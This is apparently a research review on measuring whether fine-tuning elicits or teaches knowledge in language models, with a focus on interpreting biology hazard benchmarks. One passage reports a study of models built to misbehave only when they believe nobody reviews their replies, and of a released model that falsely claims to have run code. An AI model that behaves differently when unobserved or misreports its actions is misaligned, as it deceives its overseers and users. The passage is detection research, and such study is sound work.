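When fine-tuning teaches a model new facts, EDL per example rises until the examples have covered most of the facts, then falls as later examples repeat them. When fine-tuning only elicits what the model already knows, EDL per example should fall from the start, because extra examples add little. Donoway and colleagues treat the initial rise as a sign of teaching and the steady fall as a sign of elicitation.

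The first row also shows that a low EDL means little by itself. After 100 examples the model has absorbed 7 bits, almost the same as Model A, but only because it has been trained on few of the facts. Its test loss has barely changed, while Model A's has fallen to 0.5. Experimenters need to consider EDL together with the improvement in test loss, preferably for several training set sizes.

This calculation assumes that the test asks about the same facts as the training data. If the test instead asks about held-out facts, and learning one virus's genome length gives no clue to another's, training won't help the model predict the answers. EDL would then be close to zero even if the model had perfectly learned a thousand new facts. To detect teaching, researchers would have to ask about the trained facts in new wording.

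A broad test can also hide teaching. The expected gain from a newly learned rule is the reduction in loss on the questions it covers, multiplied by their share of the test. If a model learned facts relevant to 2% of a biology test and its loss on those questions fell by 1.5 bits each, the average loss would fall by only 0.03 bits.

### Experiments on EDL and on training very few parameters

*Bits That Count* (2026), the experimental companion to this theory, found that eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of the model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues report the two patterns of EDL per example in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8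 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter TinyStories model, which was trained on simple children's stories.

The researchers supplied the model's prior knowledge themselves, which makes these comparisons stronger than if they had guessed which tasks it already knew. In one case, they first taught a model multiplication in operator notation, then measured EDL on a target task that had previously shown the pattern of teaching. The task then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the amounts of information involved fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. To check the measure, they also shuffled the labels among the training examples. EDL fell to nearly zero, even though the amount of training stayed the same.

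The multiplication experiment is the best evidence that EDL changes with a model's prior knowledge, because the researchers varied that knowledge and kept the target task the same. It is less informative about facts, because knowing how to multiply lets a model solve any number of new problems, while knowing one protein's function doesn't mean it knows another's.

Donoway and colleagues also give a rule for choosing an adapter's size. An adapter with too few parameters performs worse than full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change. They report that this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, and above 1 bit in teaching. They have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds. If the limit depended only on the adapter's capacity, it should be the same in both cases, so the thresholds probably also reflect something about the tasks.

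An earlier paper with the same first author, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), took the limit on parameters to an extreme by training only a few, chosen at random, and freezing the rest. It then calculated how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. If the pretrained model scored 30% on a test and the fully fine-tuned one scored 70%, a score of 50% would recover half the gap.

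Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

A hundred parameters can store little biological knowledge. Each could in principle store 32 bits, but training uses far less. At 1 bit per parameter, they would hold the answers to 50 four-option questions. Most of what produced the improvement must therefore have been in the model already. This may not all have been specialist knowledge, because part of any such improvement may come from the model no longer answering in the wrong format. The paper describes its method only as a "potential route" to distinguishing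 elicitation from teaching.

This kind of evidence is stronger when it includes a comparison with a model known to lack the target. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for instance by ignoring obvious risks to the user, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. The other always behaved well. None of ten prompting methods for provoking the misbehaviour distinguished the two models.

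The researchers then fine-tuned both models in each pair on 450 open examples of the misbehaviour, updating a random 5% of the trainable parameters. The model with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster in every case. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought this behaviour to 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter. For two behaviours that nobody had found in the model, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

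The method needs the right share of parameters, which would make it harder to use in practice. Both models learn equally well if the share is too large, and neither learns anything if it is too small. The most useful share was 3–10% for most of the small models but 15–25% in one comparison involving Google's Gemma 3. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. They also tested how models tend to behave rather than which facts they know. Any of their models could already produce a careless answer, but a model can't name a protein it has never read about.

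### Why few bits don't prove latent knowledge

Guessing rules are cheap to learn too. Suppose that on some four-option test the longest option is correct 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. A model that guesses evenly scores 25% at a loss of 2 bits. Once it learns to favour the longest option, it scores 40%, and its loss is

0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.2) = about 1.92 bits

If it is trained on 100 questions before it adopts the rule, its EDL is 100 × 0.08, or about 8 bits. Its accuracy has risen by 15 points and it has absorbed about as much information as Model A, but it has learned no biology.

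A choices-only test, in which researchers remove the questions and leave the options, would be a better control than shuffling the labels. If the model improves just as much without the questions, the training taught it to guess from the options. Shuffling the labels wouldn't expose the rule, because it breaks the link between option length and the correct answer along with every other pattern.

Format presents a similar problem. Suppose every training answer reads "The answer is" followed by a letter. If encoding those opening words takes 12 bits per example until the model learns them after ten examples, they contribute 120 bits, far more than the 7.5 bits for the answers themselves. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise researchers to calculate EDL from the answer tokens only. Alternatively, researchers can teach the format beforehand with clear instructions or examples in the prompt.

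Scoring only the answer tokens works well when the answer is a number or a name. It removes the effect of the surrounding text but not of the multiple-choice format. In a lettered test, the answer token is the letter itself, so a habit of choosing A or a preference for long options still affects the score.

Format learning also makes it harder to interpret how EDL per example changes with training set size. In the main discussion of Donoway and colleagues' paper, EDL per example falls at first, as the model learns the format, and then rises as it acquires the capability. An appendix, assuming for simplicity that loss falls linearly, derives a rise from the beginning. Both can be right if the linear fall in loss starts once the model has learned the format. Researchers who test only a few training set sizes could easily mistake one phase for another.

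EDL also depends on the training method. Suppose researchers retrain Model A with much smaller adjustments at each step, so that it needs 50 examples instead of five before its loss drops. Its EDL becomes 50 × 1.5 = 75 bits, the same as Model B's, even though Model A's starting knowledge hasn't changed. Donoway and colleagues point out that methods differ in how efficiently they extract information, and recommend keeping the method fixed in any comparison. So a result of "20 bits" for a biology corpus can't be interpreted without a second run, using the same settings, on something the model is known to lack.

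They also state explicitly that EDL measures improvement in prediction, whatever the cause, rather than knowledge or understanding. A model that knows virology thoroughly and already shows it in its predictions will have a low EDL when trained on virology, because its predictions have little room to improve.

### Reweighting answers or extending the model's reach

The EDL theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, and not reinforcement learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a position paper from May 2026, distinguishes training that makes answers already within the model's reach more likely from training that brings new ones within reach. It uses this distinction instead of describing supervised fine-tuning as mere imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, as many people do.

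The argument borrows the mathematics of free energy from physics. Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal outcome is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and training gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. After training with β = 0.5, the right answer is still only about one-seventh as likely as the wrong one. With β = 0.2, it is about three times as likely. The model could already produce the right answer before training, but the jump in its benchmark score may look like a new ability. If the right answer's probability had been zero before training, no reward could have raised it.

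Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula. It multiplies each answer's old probability by the ratio of the answer's frequency in the training data to that old probability. This ratio stays moderate when the training answers resemble the model's own. It grows without limit as the old probability approaches zero, and the data must then be supplying something new.

A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so the paper uses "accessible support", meaning the answers a model can produce with limited attempts, computing time and further training. If the model already gives an answer, whether reliably or only after many attempts, training can simply make it more frequent. Other answers depend on a long chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Reaching them requires more, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, or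 feedback on each step. Some answers may be entirely out of reach until the model gets new information or tools.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each either elicit knowledge or teach it. Supervised fine-tuning on a paper that reports an unfamiliar fact can extend what a model can say, even though the model is only imitating text. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may only raise the frequency of answers the model already gave.

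Defenders of reinforcement learning object that it has found solutions that no human demonstrated. The paper accepts this but attributes it to the whole system, in which search, tools or automatic checking expose the model to attempts it would rarely have made alone. It also recommends comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the successful attempts that the reward selected, which is fairer than a comparison with ordinary demonstrations. If that copy does equally well, the benefit came from selecting those attempts.

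The proposal includes no experiments and no single way to measure accessible support. What counts as accessible also depends on the number of attempts. A fact that a model produces once in a thousand attempts is accessible to someone who can make ten thousand and recognise the right answer, but not to someone who makes ten. Researchers who claim that training created a capability therefore need to report how hard they tried to obtain it before training.

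The test is still useful for hazard knowledge if the questions require written answers. On a four-option question, even a model that knows nothing will pick the right letter at least once in 16 random attempts 99% of the time, so it can get nearly every question right at least once before any training. Before training a model on papers about pathogens, a developer could instead ask it many times to name, for example, the receptor a virus binds to, and compare how often it gives the right name with how often it gives equally plausible wrong ones. The developer would need a helpful-only model for this, since a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance.

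## Experiments that teach models facts they do not know

To show that fine-tuning taught a model a fact, researchers must first show that the model didn't already know it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by questioning a model many times before training, and several later experiments have used their design.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

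Gekhman and colleagues turned simple facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model without assistant training, in ten prompts that each began with four similar questions and their answers. For every prompt, they recorded the model's first-choice answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness. They then used the 170 answers for each fact to sort it into one of four categories.

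| Category | First-choice answers | Random answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten prompts | Any | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Any | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model on each set for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on facts outside the training set.

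The model learned unknown facts far more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on the test facts peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it could answer most of the training questions about known facts but only a small fraction of those about unknown facts. By epoch 50 it answered every training question correctly.

As it learned the unknown facts, it began to get other questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to all their runs, with accuracy on the test facts in percent:

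accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. A model that has learned a training set of known facts should score 44.2%, or 36.4% if half of the facts were unknown. Learning unknown facts also lowered scores on kinds of questions that did not appear in training, though by less. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to a model that stopped training early, before it had learned them, but clearly helped a model that trained for 50 epochs.

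One version of the model was trained on thousands of facts, all of them unknown to it. Between the early stopping point and epoch 50, its accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Over the same period it learned all of its training facts, but its accuracy on unknown facts outside the training set rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues took their results to support the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that models learn facts mostly in pretraining, though they concluded that fine-tuning teaches more than style. They write that models "struggle" to acquire new facts, but a footnote explains that this means slow learning, and their model eventually learned every fact. A stronger objection is that they tested the model on the training facts using the same questions it was trained on, so it may have memorised some answers as strings of words. They also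 used only one model.

### Learning the format first and the facts later

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and two from the Qwen 2.5 family. They used only the two extreme categories, training on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and set aside other highly known facts for testing. The figures here are for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), and the larger ones behaved similarly.

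The model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two epochs. By then it answered nearly all the known training questions correctly, and its accuracy on the held-out known facts had peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, then levelled off once it had finished learning them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy on the held-out known facts stayed stable, so the unknown facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the drop.

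They also tried training only some parts of the model. Attention layers carry information between words. Feed-forward layers process each word's position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store many of a model's facts.

| Training | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
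| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All layers, no unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The model learned the format but almost none of the new facts when only its attention layers were trainable. As a control for training on hazard papers, a developer could train a second copy of the model on the same papers and change only its attention layers. If the second copy's benchmark score rose as much as the first's, new facts would be an unlikely explanation for the gain. The developer would need to test this control first, because a result from one-line questions may not hold for long papers.

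A model can also learn new facts without losing many old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained a copy of the model on known facts for one epoch to teach it the format, then froze the copy. They then trained the model on all the facts, penalizing it whenever its answer probabilities moved away from the frozen copy's. Accuracy on the held-out known facts fell only 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

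Training the same model on more realistic data did less damage. The data was 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies in which facts appear only incidentally. The model's accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, but only 2.6 points below its level before training.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model was running out of capacity or learning to answer questions whose answers it didn't know. They taught it the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

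The model learned every invented fact, even with a million of them, whether the places had realistic names or random labels. But a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points, while random labels lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale. If the model were short of capacity or had picked up a bad habit, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. In a further test with 10,000 places, forgetting fell from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 as the researchers made the invented names less realistic.

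They explain this with a simple model of memory. Suppose that a language model represents each subject, such as Milan, as a list of numbers *k* (its key), and each answer, such as Italy, as another list *u*. Training on a new fact with subject *j* and answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

change = η × [*u*_y · (*u*_a − *ū*)] × (*k*_j · *k*_h)

where η is the size of the training step and *ū* is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two keys are similar. The random label's key has little in common with Milan's, so the same lesson barely affects Milan.

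The total interference from many new facts depends on their number multiplied by their average squared overlap. By this measure, 10,000 new names with an overlap of 0.6 cause as much interference as 40,000 with an overlap of 0.3. Kaplan and colleagues expect the theory to predict which facts are harmed more, but not exactly how much.

Biology has many similar names, such as those for virus strains or members of a protein family. If the explanation also holds there, training on papers about one pathogen would most damage the model's knowledge of related pathogens, which a biology benchmark is likely to cover. This is still a conjecture, because the researchers tested place names. They also caution that some lost answers may remain in the model, and that training may have damaged only its ability to retrieve them.

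In an earlier experiment, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found even faster damage. For *How do language models learn facts?*, they trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested each person's facts in sentence patterns the models had not seen used for that person, so the models could not answer just by remembering a sentence. They then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models' knowledge of the original people collapsed, while they had learned very little about the new ones, though they did learn about them with longer training.

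Mixing old biographies into the new data partly restored the lost knowledge by the end of training but did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the old people caused no such damage. Zucchet and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the feed-forward layers, which fits the results of Kaplan and colleagues. The timing differed from that of the Qwen model, whose accuracy on old facts rose before it fell. One likely reason is that the Qwen model first had to learn a question format, which hid any early damage, whereas the biographies kept the same format throughout. If large models behave like these small ones, a short training run on unfamiliar papers could lower a benchmark score before the model has learned anything from them.

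### Half-known biomedical identifiers

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B facts closer to biology, the official identifiers of terms in two biomedical catalogues. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, which lists signs of disease, the identifier for ataxia is HP:0001251. The digits are close to arbitrary, so a model can't work out one identifier from another.

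Before training, the researchers asked the model for each term's identifier 50 times with random sampling. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of the 50 answers was right. They then trained the model for 20 epochs on 800 terms from the phenotype catalogue, with each fact worded five ways, and tested its first-choice answer after every epoch.

The model knew 2.8% of these identifiers at the start and learned 71.9% by epoch 20. It learned 98.4% of the terms it had latent knowledge of, after an average of 2.9 epochs, and 69.7% of the others, after an average of 11.4. The model stopped improving on the first group by epoch 10 because it had already learned nearly all of those terms. It was still improving on the others at epoch 20, and the theory of EDL associates such slow improvement with teaching.

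Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest that latent knowledge narrows the model's search for the right identifier. They call this explanation somewhat speculative, and they did not examine the model's internals.

Terms without latent knowledge must have made up roughly nine-tenths of the total, because the overall figure of 71.9% is so close to the 69.7% for those terms. So most of the terms the model learned were ones it had shown no sign of knowing. But the study counted a term as learned from the first epoch with a right answer, even if the model later got it wrong. Also, 50 samples can miss weak knowledge, since a model that gives the right identifier 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never giving it in 50 attempts.

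For the second catalogue, the Gene Ontology, the researchers trained the model on 400 terms and withheld another 400. The model initially got 379 of the withheld terms wrong, and it answered only 22 of these correctly at any point in training. Most of the 22 were among the 40 or so terms for which the model had latent knowledge, and the gain for the rest was negligible. The model also later gave a wrong answer at least once for 24 of the 43 Gene Ontology terms it had known at the start. These errors were much less likely for terms in the training data than for withheld ones.

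### Continued pretraining on reworded text

Question-and-answer training presents a fact in one or a few short sentences, whereas pretraining data presents a well-known fact in thousands of different ones. Technical documents also seldom repeat a fact, which makes it hard for a model to learn from them by continued pretraining (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026, *KItCAT*). Several groups have therefore had a language model rewrite a small set of documents many times before training on the rewritten text. Their results are the main evidence against the view that training after pretraining adds little knowledge.

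Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text and describe the relationships among pairs and triples of them, which produced 455 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on this material raised its accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions about the texts from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when given relevant passages with each question, so training produced about 80% of the gain that came from supplying the passages.

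Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse. Training on plain paraphrases helped, but adding more of them improved the model much less than adding descriptions of new connections. A developer who trains a model on a few hundred raw papers could easily conclude that it can't learn their contents, when the problem is that the papers are written in a form that is hard for it to learn from.

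The starting score of 39.5% is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model must have known something about the texts or found clues in the options. News from after a model's training cutoff makes a cleaner test. In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) generated 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs for each of 128 such articles in Japanese. They trained a model on the paraphrases, then on the questions, and then to prefer the correct answers over its own answers, and repeated the cycle with new material. Accuracy rose from 2% to as much as 82%. After the first cycle, the model already answered 54% of newly generated questions correctly, which memorizing the training questions can't easily explain.

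Training on questions and answers alone reached only 22% by the fifth round, even on questions sampled from the training data. This comparison probably makes question-and-answer training look worse than it is. The full method used far more text and an extra training stage, and Gekhman and colleagues had shown that a model can learn all its training questions if it sees them often enough.

Two larger comparisons gave conflicting results about which kind of material works better. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own ways of studying each document, such as drawing analogies, linking facts or testing itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of each kind of material and asked it obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

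| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Original articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Questions and answers | 48% |
| Varied study texts | 66% |

The model trained on the varied study texts answered as well as the original model did when given the right article with each question. But the facts came from Wikipedia, which is in every major model's training data, so some of this gain may come from making knowledge the model already had easier to retrieve.

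Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, used the same 265 texts as Yang and colleagues. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the training material, questions with explained answers taught more per token than any kind of rewritten document. Questions with bare answers did poorly, which may explain why Lin and colleagues found a different ranking. A half-and-half mixture of questions and documents, written by a larger model, worked better than either alone. After training on 700 million tokens of this mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0%, slightly more than it did when it could look up passages instead.

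Han and colleagues also paired the rewritten documents with questions about an unrelated set of medical records. The model did better on the original texts than after training on the documents alone, although the medical questions contained none of the facts in those texts. Questions about the texts themselves helped even more. They conclude that practice questions teach both a general way of recalling facts and the facts themselves. A corpus with no hazardous content could therefore raise a model's score on a hazard benchmark if it gives the model practice in recall.

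The gains shrink when the same amount of training has to cover more material. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 312.7 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and trained models on 20 billion tokens of text written about those facts. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and 7 on PopQA, another factual test. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 3 and 8.

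The difference in scale is easier to see per article. The first row of the next table uses only the SimpleQA questions answerable from Wikipedia, and the other rows use the whole test.

| Experiment | Articles | Generated text per article | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, small set | About 6,000 | About 670,000 words | 7.4% | 66.3% |
| Lin and colleagues, all of Wikipedia | 6 million | About 170,000 tokens | 7.3% | 23.5% |
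| Wang and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 6.7 million | About 3,000 tokens | 3.6% | 5.6% |

The models and methods also differ, so the amount of text can't account for the whole pattern. Lin and colleagues found that adding other articles to a small training set sharply reduced what the model learned, until they raised the learning rate and mixed in more ordinary pretraining text. The number of versions of a fact that a model needs also varies with the method. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which turns separate facts into instructions, accuracy began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact.

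A collection of papers on a few pathogens would be closer in size to the 265 texts than to Wikipedia. Someone with enough computing power to rewrite the collection hundreds of times could probably teach a model much of its contents. Larger models may need less generated text. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 102 times as much generated text as original text to do as well as it would by looking passages up, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as much.

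### Gains on facts the training text never stated

Fine-tuning can therefore add facts. The invented places are the clearest evidence, because the model could not have known about them before training, and the news articles show that a model can answer new questions about the facts it has stored. But these results don't explain a better score on facts held out of training. Learning one arbitrary identifier doesn't help a model work out the next, and the gains on unknown held-out facts were only 5.8% in the Gene Ontology test and at most 3.2% in the first experiment.

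A larger gain needs another explanation, and these experiments supply several. The model may have learned the question format, as the Qwen model did in its first two epochs. It may have learned a better way of recalling facts, which a model may pick up from practice questions on another subject. It may also have learned which answers are common. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models first learned the overall distribution of birthplaces, employers and so on, and only much later learned which ones belonged to each person. A model that knows which answers are common will guess right more often, even about people it has never read about.

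Fine-tuning may also improve a model's access to facts it half knows. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on "maybe known" facts and then sorted all the facts again. About 31% of the weakly known facts had moved up to "maybe known" or "highly known", compared with 3.4% of the unknown ones, although the training data contained neither group. Some of this movement was noise, since about 5% of the weakly known and unknown facts combined moved up when the researchers sorted them twice without training in between, compared with 11% after training. But none of these facts reached "highly known" in the retest, whereas more than 3,600 did after training.

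Li, Fu and colleagues think the model inferred some of these facts from related ones. As evidence, they report that most of the weakly known facts that improved shared a person, place or title with the training data. They left facts that did not improve out of this analysis, so such overlap may be just as common among those. Better access to stored knowledge seems the simpler explanation, since weakly known facts improved much more often than unknown ones.

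A fact that follows from statements in the training set is unsuitable as a held-out fact for a hazard test, because a model may infer it. For example, if one passage of a paper says that a protein binds a certain receptor and another says which cells carry that receptor, a model may combine the two. Yang and colleagues designed their rewriting method to spell out connections of this kind within each text.

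Rewriting makes it harder to know which facts a model has trained on. The program that rewrites the papers may add a held-out fact that they don't contain, and the model would then train on it. The program may also leave facts out. Wang and colleagues found that one common rewriting method covered only 61% of the facts in articles that contained 100 or more. Researchers need to check the lists of trained and held-out facts against both the rewritten text and the original papers. They also need evidence that the model lacked the facts beforehand, which is easier to obtain if its pretraining data included no such texts.

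### What a specialist model may have lost

A model can learn new facts while its benchmark score falls, if training also makes it forget others. Suppose a model can use the relevant fact on 700 of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions and guesses at random on the other 573. It should get about 843 right, or 66.2%. Training on pathogen papers then teaches it the facts for 60 more questions but makes it forget those for 70 others. It now has the facts for 690 questions and should score about 65.7%, even though the 60 facts it learned might matter to an attacker.

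These numbers are invented, and the losses in a real specialist model may be smaller. The largest losses above came from training on isolated facts until the model had learned nearly all of them, and from tests in which it had to produce the answer itself. A model that can no longer recall a protein's name may still recognise it among four options. Developers can also limit these losses by mixing general text into the training data, as Yang et al., Lin et al. and Han et al. all did.

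A developer could find out what fine-tuning changed in a particular model by asking it and its parent the same questions, using several prompts for each. Questions that the parent answers reliably but the fine-tuned model gets wrong would be losses, and the reverse would be gains. Some answers change between tests even without training, so the developer should test the parent twice and subtract the changes between those two tests.

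## Experiments on test format and guessable questions

Practice with questions can raise a model's score even when the questions contain none of the facts on the test, as Han and colleagues found with their unrelated medical records. Companies give many models such practice to prepare them for well-known benchmarks. A specialist model that has practised on more questions than its parent may outscore it for that reason alone. Models can also guess on multiple-choice tests, because the wording of the options often reveals the answer.

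### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the effect of "training on the test task", which means using knowledge about a test when training a model, without training on the test questions themselves. For example, developers may mix questions and answers into the pretraining text, or choose the blend of data that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

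They tested 56 models that had no assistant training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Models trained with more computing power score higher, so the researchers fitted a formula that allows for this:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

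Here *r* is the chance level, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, and *c* is the point at which models begin to beat chance. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. On WMDP-Bio, a lead of 7.3 points would be about 90 questions.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this practice, and the newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Scores still rose closely in line with computing power, so the models had not all reached the same ceiling.

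A controlled test confirmed that practice can create a lead of this size. In the first version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) trained only a random half of the older models on the practice material. That half then led by 9.2 points on MMLU and 19.4 on GSM8K, much like the real gap between newer and older models. After both halves trained on the material, the leads fell to 0.5 and 1.6 points. The 2025 version compared older models with fine-tuned copies of themselves and found leads of 8.6 and 22.3 points, which fell to 0.6 on both tests. These experiments can't prove that the newer models got their lead in the same way, since developers rarely publish their pretraining data.

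For MMLU, the researchers also found evidence about which skill the practice had improved, by testing the models on two more benchmarks, ARC (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Testers normally use cloze scoring for these benchmarks. The model is given only the question, and software checks which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The researchers scored the models this way and then again with lettered options.

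| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze scoring | Lead with lettered options | Lettered options, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

The newer models clearly led only when they had to choose a letter. If they had memorised leaked test questions or known more facts, they should have led under cloze scoring too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice. The maths result is harder to interpret, since 600,000 worked problems may well teach some maths.

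A very low score can also reflect a lack of practice with the test format. Without practice, the older models began to beat chance on MMLU only at about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to do so at about the scale of the 410-million-parameter version. A low score on WMDP-Bio is therefore reassuring only if the model can already handle questions with lettered answers.

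### Giving every model the same practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this remedy into a general procedure. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on separate ones. They did this for 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on each of 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

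The experiment tested whether different benchmarks rank models more consistently after the models get extra training. Consistency was measured with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that the average agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76% of model pairs to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

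Zhang and colleagues found that, among models without assistant training, those that predicted ordinary text better before any fine-tuning also did better on the benchmarks afterwards. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought out differences that already existed. This is some evidence against the objection that the procedure makes every benchmark measure the same irrelevant trait, how well a model responds to fine-tuning.

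In the same study, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across all the models after equal training. A hazard benchmark is supposed to measure something narrower than general ability. If its scores followed the same pattern, they would add little to the results of other tests. But the study included no hazard benchmark and covered mostly general-purpose models. A model trained heavily on biology might not fit the pattern.

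A developer comparing a biology model with its parent could also train both models on practice questions before testing them. It would be better to use questions about other subjects, because questions about dangerous pathogens might teach the facts that the test is meant to detect. The practice questions don't seem to have to match the test closely, since the material prepared for MMLU also removed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag. But the training has to be extensive, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues caution that some testers won't have enough computing power or suitable data.

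### Knowing an answer but not its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must choose an option and then output its letter. *Fine-Tune on the Format First* (Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, 2025) discusses this second step, which researchers call symbol binding. A model learns it only after a certain amount of pretraining. Until then, it may choose the right option but still output the letter it usually outputs.

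Bunn and colleagues tried to teach this skill separately from the facts. They trained OLMo-1B, a model with one billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from SciQ (science), SWAG (common sense) or both. They then tested it on other benchmarks, including ARC-Easy (school science questions) and CopyColors (an artificial test designed to isolate the ability to follow the format).

| How the model answered | ARC-Easy | CopyColors, four options |
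|---|---|---|
| By letter | 24.7% | 31% |
| By letter, with three examples in the prompt | 24.4% | 22% |
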